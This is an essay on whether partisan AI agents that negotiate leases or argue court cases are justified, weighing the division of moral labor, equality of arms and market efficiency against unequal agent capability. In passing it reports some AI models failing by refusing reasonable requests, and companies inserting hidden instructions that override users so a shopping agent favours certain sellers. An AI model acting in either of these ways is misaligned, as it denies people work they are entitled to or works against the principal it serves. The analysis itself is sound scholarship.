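# Equality of arms and the justification of partisan AI agents

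## What is a partisan AI agent, and how is its one-sidedness defended?

A partisan AI agent is an AI system that someone designs or instructs to advance one party's interests rather than weigh everyone's equally. For example, a tenant whose lease is about to run out might ask an AI agent to negotiate the renewal, giving it her old lease, her budget and the authority to agree terms. Her agent and the landlord's agent then exchange messages about the rent, the length of the new lease and who pays for repairs, until they reach terms or give up. The tenant is her agent's principal, the person or organisation it represents. The landlord is its counterparty, the person or organisation on the other side of the dispute or deal. For the landlord's agent, the landlord is the principal and the tenant is the counterparty.

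Companies already sell partisan agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, mention Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its customers, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Most AI assistants follow a simpler rule of helping whoever they are talking to, and Li and Shi argue that this rule is wrong once the agent is talking to a counterparty. In their example, the owner of a used car asks $15,000 but tells her agent in confidence that she would take $12,000. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, an agent that tries to help the buyer answers "$12,000" and loses the owner $3,000 of bargaining room, while a partisan agent does not reveal the figure.

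A partisan agent would negotiate the lease differently from an impartial one. Suppose the tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month to stay, and the landlord would accept as little as $1,700. Any rent in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. The $300 between their limits is the surplus, the total gain from the deal, which bargaining divides between them. An agent that gave both people's interests equal weight might propose $1,850, or favour whichever of them needed the money more. The tenant's partisan agent would aim for $1,700. A short prompt can make an agent bargain this way. In an experiment on a property rental, *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) told an AI negotiator to maximise its own score, and to avoid compromises based on fairness unless they raised that score. That negotiator had no principal and sought only its own points, but a landlord's agent could use nearly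 the same prompt.

Partisanship comes in degrees, but a mildly partisan agent and an extreme one may ask for the same rent and differ in what they will do to get it. Suppose a dollar matters equally to tenant and landlord, and the agent counts a dollar to the tenant as worth *w* dollars to the landlord. At a rent of *p*, its score for the deal is *w*(2,000 − *p*) + (*p* − 1,700). If *w* is exactly 1, the rent cancels out and the agent has no preference about it. If *w* is even slightly above 1, every dollar off the rent raises the score, and the agent pushes for $1,700 just as it would if the landlord counted for nothing. The weight it gives the landlord makes a difference only when he would lose more than the tenant gains. With *w* at 3, for instance, the agent would pass up a tactic that won the tenant $100 and cost the landlord $400.

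### Why partisanship needs a defence

Every dollar the agent negotiates off the rent is a dollar the landlord loses, and the people who build and instruct the agent know this. The agent seeks a lower rent whether the landlord is a large company or a retired woman who lives on the rent from one flat. Ordinarily, someone who sets out to leave another person worse off owes that person a reason.

One defence is that the agent does nothing the tenant could not do herself. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about access to websites in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent exercises her entitlement and needs none of its own. Most people think a tenant may bargain hard over her rent, so this defence justifies a good deal of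 hard bargaining by her agent. But the agent is also bound by the limits on what she may do. Luban (2007), in *The adversary system excuse*, quotes the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who held in 1831 that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client could not in good conscience do for himself.

A capable agent can also do much more than its principal could. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot loyal only to its owner would find innumerable ways to benefit her at other people's expense that are "strictly legal but become intolerable when carried out on a large scale". The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage at length in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Russell argued that people mostly leave such loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because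 they lack the ingenuity to find the loopholes. But he conceded that nobody would buy a purely altruistic robot, so it would need some loyalty to its owner in particular.

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, answer Russell by broadening the idea of loyalty. On their account, a truly loyal assistant reflects its user's values and manners as well as her wishes, so it considers other people because she would. They add that designers could require the assistant to give others some minimum weight. But they admit that none of this stops a user who cares nothing for other people from using the assistant without regard for them. A general defence of partisan agents therefore cannot rest on the good character of their principals.

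### The division of moral labor

The usual defence rests instead on the arrangement in which the agent works. A division of moral labor is an arrangement in which some agents serve particular people while institutions look after fairness to all. Applied to representatives, human or artificial, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each party has a representative who puts that party's case as well as the representative can.
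2. Rules govern the rivalry. They forbid fraud and threats, for example, and they bind both sides.
3. An institution, such as a court or a market, turns the rival efforts into a result, and its results are fair on the whole.
4. The institution needs full effort from each side. A representative who held back whenever the other side seemed to deserve more would put a private verdict in place of the institution's.

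Therefore a representative may press one side without first judging whether the result would be fair.

The idea of a division of moral labor comes from political philosophy. Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, traces it to John Rawls's theory of justice and to two of Rawls's commentators, Thomas Nagel and Samuel Scheffler. Rawls applied his principles of justice to the major institutions of society and not directly to individuals. Smith gives two reasons for this approach. Individuals acting alone can do little to make a distribution just while large institutions keep reproducing the old one, and a duty to correct every injustice personally would overwhelm anyone. Under the right institutions, then, people may pursue their own ends and leave the corrections to taxes, courts and regulation. In the symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler describes the division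 of moral labor as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denies that it is an apology for economic self-interest.

In legal ethics, the account of partisanship that fits representatives is what scholars call the standard conception of the lawyer. *Lawyers' Justice* (Edmundson, 1990), a review of David Luban's book *Lawyers and Justice*, divides this conception into two principles. The principle of partisanship commits the lawyer to extreme zeal for the client. Under the principle of non-accountability, the lawyer bears no moral responsibility for the client's goals or for the lawful means of reaching them. *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession* (Wendel, 2025) lists a further principle, neutrality, under which lawyers serve clients effectively whatever they think of the clients' aims.

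Luban's cases show how far one-sided advocacy can depart from ordinary morality. In *Zabella v. Pakel*, a lawyer helped a wealthy man escape a $5,000 debt to an old friend and former employee by pleading that the time limit for suing had passed. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a lawyer defending against an injury claim learned that the injured man unknowingly had a life-threatening aneurysm, and kept quiet.

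A lawyer who defends such conduct by pointing to the system around it is using what Luban, a critic of the argument, calls the adversary system excuse: an advocate may do for a client what would otherwise be wrong, because the contest between advocates produces just results. Luban replies that such an excuse can be no stronger than the case for the institution it appeals to, and he finds the case for adversary justice weak in civil disputes. Gillers (1986), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, quotes the core of this reply from Luban's original 1983 essay. The reasons for keeping the present system are that no rival is demonstrably better at finding the truth and protecting rights, replacing it would be costly, and society needs some way to decide cases. These are decent reasons, but they do little to justify a lawyer's silence about an aneurysm, and Luban concludes that the system can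 excuse "only the slightest moral wrongs". He treats criminal defence differently because there the advocate protects an individual against the state.

The same argument has a courtroom version and a market version, and the defense of the tenant's agent rests mostly on the market version. In court, a neutral judge or jury hears both sides and decides. No neutral party hears the lease negotiation. The rent is whatever both sides accept, and each side is protected from a bad deal by its freedom to go elsewhere, by contract and tenancy law, and by any taxes and benefits that later help people who come off badly. Lawyers who negotiate deals face the same difficulty, and McMorrow and Scheuer argue in *The Moral Responsibility of the Corporate Lawyer* that the theories behind non-accountability are particularly weak for them. A defender of the market version has to show that competition and background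 law can substitute for a judge.

### The condition in the argument

Both versions depend on the institution working as intended. In the sentence Smith quotes, Rawls writes that individuals are free to advance their ends if the division of labor can be established. According to a Carnegie Council review of Scheffler's essays, his account likewise applies only when society's basic institutions are working properly.

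The conditional form of the argument assumes that the permission to be partisan comes from the fairness of the institution, and that a court or a market gives fair results only when there is rough parity between the representatives. Rough parity means that any difference in representation is too small to change the result materially. If both assumptions hold, the permission lapses when one side is much better represented. Luban builds something like this argument into his account of civil justice, describing the typical civil suit as a dispute between "relatively evenly matched parties". Fair-trial law has a related requirement, equality of arms, under which neither party may face a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case.

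Hanson's answer to Russell defends partisan AI agents on the condition that nearly everyone has one. He objects that Russell seems to imagine only one owner with an advanced robot. When robots are that common, he argues, the others will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, and smart robot servants will cause no more trouble than smart human servants do. This is a fair reply to Russell's picture of a single devoted machine among unassisted people, but it offers little in a world where some people have excellent agents and others have poor ones or none.

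Only the special permission that comes from the institution lapses, so the tenant's agent would still have whatever permission the tenant has in her own right, within Coleridge's limit. The claim that institutions work only between rough equals is also open to dispute. Edmundson thinks Luban asks too much of civil courts. He argues that their main success is keeping the peace, which requires each litigant to feel that a champion fought for her as fiercely as she would have fought herself. Two competent advocates of unequal skill could perhaps give both litigants that feeling. But step 1 of the argument can also fail outright when a party has no representative at all, and that party has a grievance whether or not institutions require parity. Gillers reports the sceptic's complaint that lawyers claim to fulfil society's promise of legal help while they ordinarily turn away clients who cannot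 pay.

### What changes when the representative is an AI

A lawyer's conscience or livelihood can conflict with loyalty to a client. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an AI could be more loyal than any human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But a capable model is not automatically loyal, so developers have to build that loyalty in. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. They then trained smaller models against a simulated opponent, scoring each reply for progress on the task and subtracting half of a leakage score, which measured how much private information the opponent could recover from the reply. In single exchanges, the trained models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less.

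Developers choose how loyal an AI agent is to its principal, so they also choose the limits of that loyalty. A lawyer decides case by case whether to hold back, whereas a developer's rules on negotiation settle the matter in advance for every principal who uses the model. This is one reason why the research organisation Forethought, in *The importance of AI character*, expects choices about how obedient or altruistic AI systems are to have a big effect on society. Writers on the law of AI agents disagree about what the limits should be. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law, while *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects "single-minded loyalty" in favour of agents that promote a wider set of interests.

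Both works also point out that a third party, the company that runs the agent, can build its own interests into the design. It can add hidden instructions that override the user's, so that a shopping agent favours certain sellers even when a lower price is available. One company may also run both the buyer's and the seller's agents in the same sale. Step 1 of the argument assumes that each party has its own representative, which is doubtful in these cases even though two agents are involved.

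AI could strengthen the defence because agents are cheap to copy. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to bring ordinary users the kinds of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. A tenant who could never have afforded a negotiator could have one. But landlords can use copies too, and a company with five hundred flats can put an agent on every renewal at once and compare what each one learns. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) therefore distinguishes between inequality in whether people have an agent at all, in how good it is, and in how many they can run.

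How good a partisan agent is depends largely on the model. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated negotiations with landlords, insurers, refund desks and others. An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without accepting terms worse than its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of agreements breached at least one duty to the principal. Agents can also fail by being too cautious. Of the 13 leading models Li and Shi tested, three failed in more than half of the trials, mostly by refusing reasonable requests.

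Liu also tested a simple rule-based agent, which won 70% of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its principal's limit, it won nothing. On the lease figures above, that is roughly the difference between a rent of $1,790 and a rent of $2,000. The counterparty was scripted to exploit every such disclosure in full. Present-day language models often fail to do so, so the loss is closer to a worst case than to what a tenant should expect on average.

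## Does the courtroom defence of partisanship fail when one side is better represented?

Suppose the tenant moves out and the landlord keeps her $1,500 deposit, claiming that she ruined a wooden floor. She blames a leak he never repaired and sues him. Both use AI agents to prepare their cases, but the landlord's agent runs on a much better model, and he gives it a budget for an expert report on the floor. This time a judge will hear both sides, so the adversary system excuse has the neutral institution it lacked in the lease negotiation. But the judge will hear a strong case from the landlord and a weak one from the tenant.

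In *Undercutting Justice*, the philosopher Shai Agmon (2021) argues that adversarial courts lose their moral appeal when one side is better represented. He writes about human lawyers and criticises the market in which people who pay more get better ones. By representation he means the lawyer's skill and the experts, investigators and research the lawyer can draw on. Agmon takes the standard reasons for admiring adversarial trials and works out what each one assumes about the two sides. If a reason assumes good and equal representation, a market that distributes representation by wealth undercuts it.

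Agmon assumes only that, in cases that leave room for legal argument, money raises the chance of winning or reduces the damages. He denies that rich people can buy verdicts as they could by bribing a judge. An expensive lawyer will probably still lose when the evidence and the law are clearly against the client. He adds that a rich party can settle the cases it would certainly lose, so a larger share of the cases that go to trial are close ones, in which better lawyers matter most.

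### What adversarial trials are for

In an adversarial trial, the judge or jury is mostly passive and relies on the witnesses, evidence and legal arguments that the parties choose. Agmon contrasts this with inquisitorial systems, in which the judge runs the investigation and questions the witnesses. He discusses three justifications for the adversarial method: that it produces just results, protects individual rights, and treats like cases alike.

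The claim about just results assumes that there is a right answer independent of the trial, roughly the correct reading of the law applied to the true facts. A fair coin toss has no such standard, because whoever wins it has rightly won. A trial can follow every rule and still reach the wrong verdict, so Rawls called it a case of imperfect procedural justice. Defenders of trials therefore have to show that they usually reach the right answer, and Agmon finds two arguments that they do.

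One defence of courtroom partisanship is an "invisible hand" argument, like the one economists make for markets. Each side cares only about winning, so it presents the best case it can and attacks the exaggerations in the other side's case. The biases cancel out, and the judge learns more than she would have from two lawyers who were trying to be fair.

The other is a "division of labour" argument, which Agmon takes from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. It concerns what one mind can do, unlike the division of moral labor, which concerns who looks after fairness. A judge who had to build both cases herself would need to sympathise with each party deeply enough to find its best arguments, then distrust those arguments enough to judge them. Fuller thought this was too much to ask of one person. In an adversarial trial, the lawyers sympathise with the parties, so the judge is free to distrust their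 arguments.

The claim about individual rights also has two parts. The first, which Agmon calls the "unconstrained defence" argument, is that a lawyer who may do anything lawful for her client has more ways to protect him, and that one who answers only to her client is harder for the state or the public to influence. The second, his "division of judgement" argument, is that the principle of non-accountability leaves the decision to condemn a client to the judge. If lawyers had to answer morally for their clients' causes, they would turn away unpopular people or defend them half-heartedly.

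The third justification is formal justice, which requires courts to apply the law impartially, consistently and equally across cases, so that two people in the same legal position have the same prospects. Agmon borrows an illustration from the political philosopher Brian Barry. The rules of boxing forbid a boxer to hide lead in his glove, but a fair fight also requires opponents of similar weight.

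### Which justifications inequality undermines

Unequal representation weakens the invisible hand argument most. Agmon points out that the argument makes two assumptions its defenders leave unstated. The first is sufficiency, that each side's case is good enough to be useful to the judge. The second is equality, because the biases of the two cases can cancel out only if the cases are of similar quality. Agmon tests both assumptions on three kinds of civil dispute.

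When neither party can afford adequate representation, the two are equally matched, but the judge sees two badly presented cases. Agmon compares the result to a coin toss, which is fair between the parties but gives no reason to expect the right answer.

When a rich party faces a poor one, their legal representation is unequal, and the poor party's is often inadequate too. The rich party's account of the dispute dominates because nobody answers it properly. Agmon also includes in this group disputes where both sides have adequate lawyers but the gap is large enough to tilt the result, so a party can be "poor" in his sense even with a competent lawyer.

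Both assumptions hold only when both parties are rich. In those disputes, an advocate can most plausibly say that her opponent will correct her bias. But they make up a rather small part of the law, so they are a narrow basis for excusing advocates in general.

The division of labour argument holds up better. A judge who leaves advocacy to others may still think more clearly, even if one of the advocates is bad. But the argument counts against an obvious remedy, which is for the judge to supply the points that the weaker side's lawyer missed. Agmon cites a survey by Richard Posner and Albert Yoon as evidence that American judges already do something like this. A judge who makes one party's arguments has taken on the double role that Fuller thought impossible. Agmon argues that if courts need judges to build cases, an openly judge-led investigation is likely to do it better than vague compensation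 by a judge who is meant to be passive. This seems right for large gaps but too strict for small ones, since a judge can ask the tenant whether she ever reported the leak without becoming her lawyer.

When representation is unequal, the unconstrained defence argument justifies conduct that harms some of the people it was meant to protect. Most people cannot pay for zealous advocacy, so they go without its protection. Those who can pay are permitted to press their advantage as hard as the law allows, on the false assumption that zeal on the other side will cancel it out. Inequality does less damage to the division of judgement argument, since a lawyer who will work for anyone with money does not judge her clients' morals. Agmon objects that price then excludes people just as disapproval would have done, but he accepts that this argument still holds in criminal cases, where the state usually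 provides a lawyer of some kind.

Formal justice still holds in a narrow sense, because Agmon assumes that judges are impartial and apply the same rule whenever they find the same facts. But unequal representation can affect which facts they find. The landlord can pay for a report on the floor, while a tenant with an equally good case may be unable to get one. Where the law is unclear, the better-represented party is also more likely to persuade the court of its reading. Two identical cases can therefore end differently because of who argued them.

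Agmon extends the argument to criminal trials, with some changes. Criminal procedure deliberately favours the defendant, most obviously by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher whose work on legal resources Agmon builds on, concluded that defendants may therefore hire the best lawyer they can afford. Agmon replies that the procedure already gives defendants the advantage they need. If justice required unlimited spending, poor defendants would have the same claim to it, and no state could pay for that. He also rejects the suggestion that a well-funded prosecutor will be gentle with a poor defendant, because relying on that would leave the defendant's fate to the opposing side.

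Agmon concludes that adversarial trials require an equal opportunity for sufficient representation and an equal opportunity for representation that matches the other side's, though defenders of such trials seldom mention either. He requires only the opportunity because lawyers make honest mistakes and differ a little in talent, so no system could guarantee sufficient or matching representation. His remedy combines a minimum standard of representation with levelling down, which limits the better-represented side. He does not conclude that courts lacking these opportunities should close, since an unappealing system may still be better than any feasible alternative. But Luban thinks this modest kind of defence excuses only slight wrongs.

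Luban (2003), in *Taking Out the Adversary*, asks how just the adversary system is if one side lacks adequate representation, and answers, "It is not just at all." He warns that neither the question nor the answer is as simple as it sounds. Agmon blames the market for inequality, while Luban is writing about laws and court doctrines that make it harder for progressive public-interest lawyers to bring cases, so the government is partly responsible for the inequality he describes. His answer also concerns adequacy more than equality. It implies that a trial is unjust when one side has no adequate advocate, but doesn't settle whether a trial is just when both sides have adequate advocates and one is much better.

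### Do equal advocates make verdicts more accurate?

So far the argument has assumed that unequal representation makes wrong verdicts more common. Wertheimer relied on this assumption in *The Equalization of Legal Resources* (1988). He held that a civil court's main goal is a just result, that one party usually deserves to win, and that it "seems reasonable to suppose" that equal resources would make just results more probable. He thought it too demanding to raise everyone to the level of the rich, so he proposed reducing the richer side's resources.

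Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *Leveling Down Legal Resources*, accepts Wertheimer's goal but denies that the conclusion follows. He grants that better lawyers win more often, though it matters which cases they win. A court that makes mistakes will sometimes rule against a rich party who deserved to win, and a better lawyer might prevent those mistakes.

In his example, a rich side and a poor side meet in 100 civil disputes, and each deserves to win 50. With equal representation, the court decides 80 cases correctly and its errors fall evenly, so each side wins 40 cases that it deserved to win and 10 that it did not. The rich side then hires better lawyers and wins 60 cases. Each of the ten extra wins is either a case that the poor side deserved to win and used to win, or one that the rich side deserved to win and used to lose by mistake.

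| | Rich side: deserved wins | Rich side: undeserved wins | Poor side: deserved wins | Poor side: undeserved wins | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| All ten extra wins undeserved | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Nine undeserved, one deserved | 41 | 19 | 31 | 9 | 72 |
| One undeserved, nine deserved | 49 | 11 | 39 | 1 | 88 |
| All ten extra wins deserved | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

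If *u* of the ten extra wins are undeserved, the court gets 90 − 2*u* cases right. Inequality therefore improves accuracy if *u* is less than five and worsens it if *u* is more than five. We can't tell which is happening from the fact that the rich win 60% of the time. Criminal trials are similar, except that rich and poor defendants face the state instead of each other, so extra acquittals for rich defendants take nothing from poor ones. If half of all defendants are rich, the accuracy of the whole system moves half as far, to 75% or 85%.

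This is logically correct, and it defeats any argument that infers less accurate courts from unequal chances alone. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also thinks that the favourable rows of the table are more likely. A party who puts up no defence loses by default, even if they are in the right. A better defence makes an unjust loss less likely, but he argues that it does not make an unjust win more likely unless the opponent fails to make a good enough case. Fabricating evidence would produce unjust wins, but that is fraud, which he does not count as spending on legal resources. He presents all this as intuition and says that people who want to level down need hard evidence against it.

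The intuition is less convincing than the arithmetic. He allows an exception when an opponent fails to put up a good enough case, and this describes many of the disputes that worry Agmon and Luban. Much lawful work also falls between forging a document and rescuing a just cause. For example, a well-funded side can drag a case out until the other side gives up, or make an honest witness look unreliable. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, the lawyer kept a grave injury out of the claim by staying silent, without forging anything. In an earlier article, *An egalitarian challenge to increasing epistemic value in democracy*, Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accept that inequality may in practice lower accuracy. They think this is especially possible in civil trials, where one side can spend money on reducing the other's chances.

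The example also supports unequal representation less than it seems to. If the last row is right and good lawyers rescue only deserving clients, then giving the poor side equally good lawyers would rescue its ten deserving losers too, and the court would get all 100 cases right. The table compares unequal representation with a world where both sides have the weaker side's representation. On the same assumptions, giving both sides the stronger side's representation would be better than either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi directs his objection at levelling down, and says he has much less quarrel with Frederick Wilmot-Smith, a legal philosopher who takes levelling up more seriously. His objection does not defeat the case for equally good representation, provided that someone can pay for it.

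### Who has to produce the evidence?

The accuracy argument now depends on what share of the better-represented side's extra wins are undeserved, which reasoning alone can't settle. A researcher would need to test advocates of deliberately unequal strength on cases with known right answers. Experiments on AI advocates often meet only one of these conditions.

Suttle and Lillis (2026) study advocates of unequal strength in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They had AI models of varying quality write arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and gave the arguments to AI judges. They chose cases in which the original judges had disagreed because they wanted hard questions on which competent lawyers differ. The study can measure how far a better advocate moves the judge, but not whether the judge moves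 towards the right answer, since the cases have no agreed one.

Two papers on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, measure accuracy when the debaters are equally matched. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses reading-comprehension questions with known answers. It distinguishes a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge sides with it, from judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the true answer, and it defines judge accuracy for a debate between two identical copies of one debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides, and studies inequality between the debaters and a weaker judge. Accurate verdicts in these experiments are therefore encouraging about debates between equal advocates, but they provide little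 evidence about a court where the landlord has the better model.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi is answering reformers who want to take lawyers away from the rich, and it is reasonable to ask them for proof that this would help. But an advocate who relies on the adversary system excuse also needs evidence, because her argument depends on the premise that contests like this one produce just results. If nobody knows whether lopsided contests make courts more or less accurate, neither the reformers nor the advocate has made their case.

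### Does the complaint of unfairness need inaccuracy?

Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi use the same numbers to argue that the poor can object even in the row of the table where accuracy rises to 90%. The rich now win all 50 of the cases they deserve to win, while the poor win only 40 of theirs. Both groups have the same legal rights on paper, but only the rich can count on theirs, so the two no longer enjoy what Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi call the same "fair value of rights". They compare verdicts to wealth, which can be distributed in an objectionable way even when the total grows.

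An obvious reply is that the poor still win 40 of the 50 cases they deserve to win, just as they did before the rich hired better lawyers. They have lost only ten wins that they should never have had, and nobody has a right to benefit from a court's mistakes. Preferring the old arrangement looks like wanting the rich to suffer injustice too.

Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi answer that the complaint is about unequal protection, not the lost windfalls. They do not insist that this is a good enough reason to level down, but change the example slightly so that the rich side's lawyers rescue all ten of its deserving losers and also win one more case that the poor side deserved to win. The rich now win 61 cases and the poor win 39, all of which they deserved. Accuracy is 89%, still well above the original 80%, but the poor win fewer of the cases they deserve than before. The objection no longer depends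 on envy of the rich or a general love of equality, because a more accurate court has further harmed the people who were already worse off.

How much this matters depends on how one ranks accuracy and fairness. One could choose the most accurate court and use fairness only to break ties, or choose the court that protects everyone's rights equally and use accuracy to break ties. Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi think reasonable people can disagree about this ranking. They draw a weaker conclusion, which is hard to reject, that if two courts are equally accurate, we should prefer the one whose errors fall more evenly.

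Agmon's argument from formal justice is therefore unaffected by the attack on accuracy. He holds that a person can have a valid grievance about an unfair procedure even when the verdict was correct. Relatedly, suppose a rich person and a poor person bring identical cases that each deserves to win, each against an opponent from the other group. In the 90% court the rich claimant is certain to win and the poor one has a four in five chance, so the court does not treat like cases alike despite its high average accuracy. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not dispute this. He says that courts with unequal resources may prove wholly unjustifiable, and that egalitarians should argue against them without appealing to accuracy.

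Luban's answer, "not just at all", also makes more sense in these terms. As a claim about accuracy it would be an exaggeration, since even in the worst row of the table the court is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is more plausible as a claim about what entitles a court to a party's obedience. Suttle and Lillis note that the old principle of hearing both sides had two purposes. Modern lawyers usually treat a hearing as something owed to each party, while the classical sources also valued it because a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. A court that hears one side properly and the other hardly at all may still be fairly accurate, but it has not given the second party the hearing it was owed.

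The complaint of unfairness is mainly against the institution. A lawyer who wins a case for a rich client who deserved to win has wronged nobody, so she does not need the adversary system excuse. She needs it when the client did not deserve to win, or when she won by means that would ordinarily be wrong. Even the 90% court gives the rich side ten undeserved wins. Under equal representation, the court could at least tell the losers in such cases that its mistakes fell on both sides alike, but in the 90% court they all fall on the poor. An advocate who contributes to those mistakes can hardly defend her conduct by saying that the system is fair on the whole.

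### Two AI advocates of unequal strength

The dispute over the deposit raises both problems. Suppose the better model is always on the landlord's side, and landlords win 60 of 100 such disputes where they used to win 50. Whether the court has become more accurate depends on what the better model adds. It might find the dated photograph that proves the floor was dry when the tenant moved in, and so win the case for a landlord who was in the right. Or it might write such a fluent account of a careless tenant that the judge overlooks the leak. Suttle and Lillis separate the legal content of arguments from their rhetorical form partly for this reason. But content can mislead the court too, if a strong agent cites a real precedent for the wrong side and the weak agent fails to find the later case that overruled it.

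Giving both parties the same model would remove one inequality, but it would not guarantee that either party is represented well enough. Two copies of a weak model would be equal but of little use to the judge, like Agmon's two poor parties. Two copies may also miss the same things, which is less likely with two lawyers who trained and worked in different places. If both copies miss a recent change in tenancy law, the contest between them will not bring it to the judge's attention. The invisible hand argument depends on each side exposing the other's mistakes, which an advocate cannot do when it makes the same ones.

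A model's contribution also depends on who uses it. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied people who bring civil cases in American federal courts without a lawyer. Complaints that showed signs of AI writing cited more legal authorities. But among complaints that did not use a standard form, courts dismissed the apparently AI-written ones more often. Those cases also ended earlier, and the people who brought them won no more often. These are correlations, and easier drafting may have encouraged people to file weaker cases. But the paper also suggests that language models are better at writing formal legal prose than at building what federal courts look for, a plausible claim based on the facts of someone's life. A complaint that looks like a lawyer's work can therefore still be insufficient in Agmon's sense.

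*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives a reason why the same model may serve a layperson less well than a lawyer. People without lawyers tend to give a model input that leads it into error, such as a popular but mistaken theory of the law, and they are the least able to notice the error in its reply. A lawyer would check the reply's citations and discard any that were wrong. A landlord whose lawyer reviews his agent's work therefore has an advantage over a tenant who has no lawyer, even if both use the same model.

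Scale makes the complaint of unfairness more serious with AI than with human lawyers. Human talent varies, so a tenant will sometimes face a landlord whose lawyer is tired or not very good. A company with five hundred flats can use the same strong agent in every dispute, so it will be better represented than the tenant in nearly every one. The court's errors will then fall disproportionately on tenants until tenants get better agents. By Müller and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's weaker conclusion, such a court would be worse than an equally accurate one whose errors were spread more evenly.

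AI also changes Fuller's argument for a division of labour between advocates and judge. He thought that one person could not sympathise with both sides and then judge them, but a court could run one copy of a model for each party and a separate one to help weigh their arguments, without relying on what either party had bought. Fuller's argument mostly survives unequal representation, but with AI it no longer clearly favours letting each party bring its own partisan agent.

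The landlord's agent may still put the landlord's case, because the landlord has a right to put it himself. It may leave the tenant's arguments to the tenant's agent, if that agent is able to make them. But the excuse for one-sidedness was that the other side would correct it. That excuse fails if the landlord's agent gives a misleading account of the leak that any competent opponent would correct, and expects to succeed because this opponent will not.

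## Does the market defence of partisanship need equally capable bargainers?

A judge who hears one strong case and one weak one may reach the wrong verdict. This worry does not carry over to markets. Suppose overhauling a bicycle costs a repair shop $60, and a customer would pay up to $100. As with the tenant's rent, any price in between suits both of them better than no deal, and none of those prices is the correct one. If unequal bargaining skill weakens the market defence of partisan agents, it must do so for a reason other than inaccuracy.

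In a market for repairs, shops compete with each other for the customer, and the customer bargains with one of them over the price. Suttle (2022), in *The puzzle of competitive fairness*, calls the relation between competing sellers horizontal and the relation between buyer and seller vertical. Two shops that want the same job have opposed interests, since only one can get it. The customer and the shop both want a deal and disagree only about how to divide the surplus.

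### Friction and parallel competition

Shai Agmon, who had earlier criticised the market in lawyers, asks in *Liberal Democracy, Competition, and the Institutional Limits of Markets* (2023) why inequality seems to damage courts more than markets. He answers that "competition" covers two different mechanisms. In parallel competition, each rival tries to do as well as possible without interfering with the others, as ski jumpers do when they jump in turn and compare distances. Agmon's main example is sellers in a free market. In friction competition, the rivals obstruct each other directly, as basketball teams do, and that clash produces the result. His main example is the adversarial trial.

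Friction competition needs rough equality to work, because each rival's performance depends on the other's. A boxing match between a heavyweight and a flyweight is useless as a contest as well as unfair, and a trial between very unequal advocates has the same defect. Parallel competition can still deliver its benefit when the rivals are very unequal. If Usain Bolt races a mediocre runner, spectators still see Bolt run fast, though he may slow down before the line. Similarly, a well-run shop still offers cheap repairs when the shop across the road is badly run. Agmon adds that markets keep functioning when winners carry their gains into the next deal, whereas a court is supposed to start each case afresh. But he says a market stops working properly when a competitor becomes powerful enough to dictate prices.

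This covers the shops competing for the customer, but it doesn't settle what happens when she bargains with one of them. Agmon assumes perfect competition and quotes the economist Albert Hirschman's remark that under perfect competition "there is no room for bargaining".

In a trial, the clash between advocates is meant to produce a good verdict. Bargainers also clash, since an agent gets a good price by overcoming the other agent's resistance, but this only divides a gain that comes from the exchange itself, in this case from getting the bicycle repaired. An unequal negotiation can therefore still produce that gain, which is what markets are for, though even a perfectly equal negotiation gives us little reason to think that its price is just.

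### What efficiency requires

Suppose the shop and the customer both use AI agents. If the agents are equally capable, they split the $40 surplus evenly and settle at $80. If the shop's agent is better and takes 70% of the surplus, the price is $60 plus $28, or $88, which moves $8 from the customer to the shop. The shop still does the repair, and the customer still gains $12. In general, if the shop's agent wins a share *s* of the surplus, the shop gains $40*s* and the customer gains $40(1 − *s*), so the total gain is always $40.

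The efficiency argument for markets depends on voluntary exchange, adequate information and alternatives to the deal on offer. People who can refuse a deal, and who know what they are buying, accept only deals that benefit them. Sellers who might lose customers to a rival keep their prices close to their costs. The first fundamental welfare theorem makes the argument exact. Under it, a perfectly competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) mention conditions including consistent preferences, a market for every good, no transaction costs, no market power, and no uncompensated costs to outsiders such as pollution, but they do not mention equal bargaining skill.

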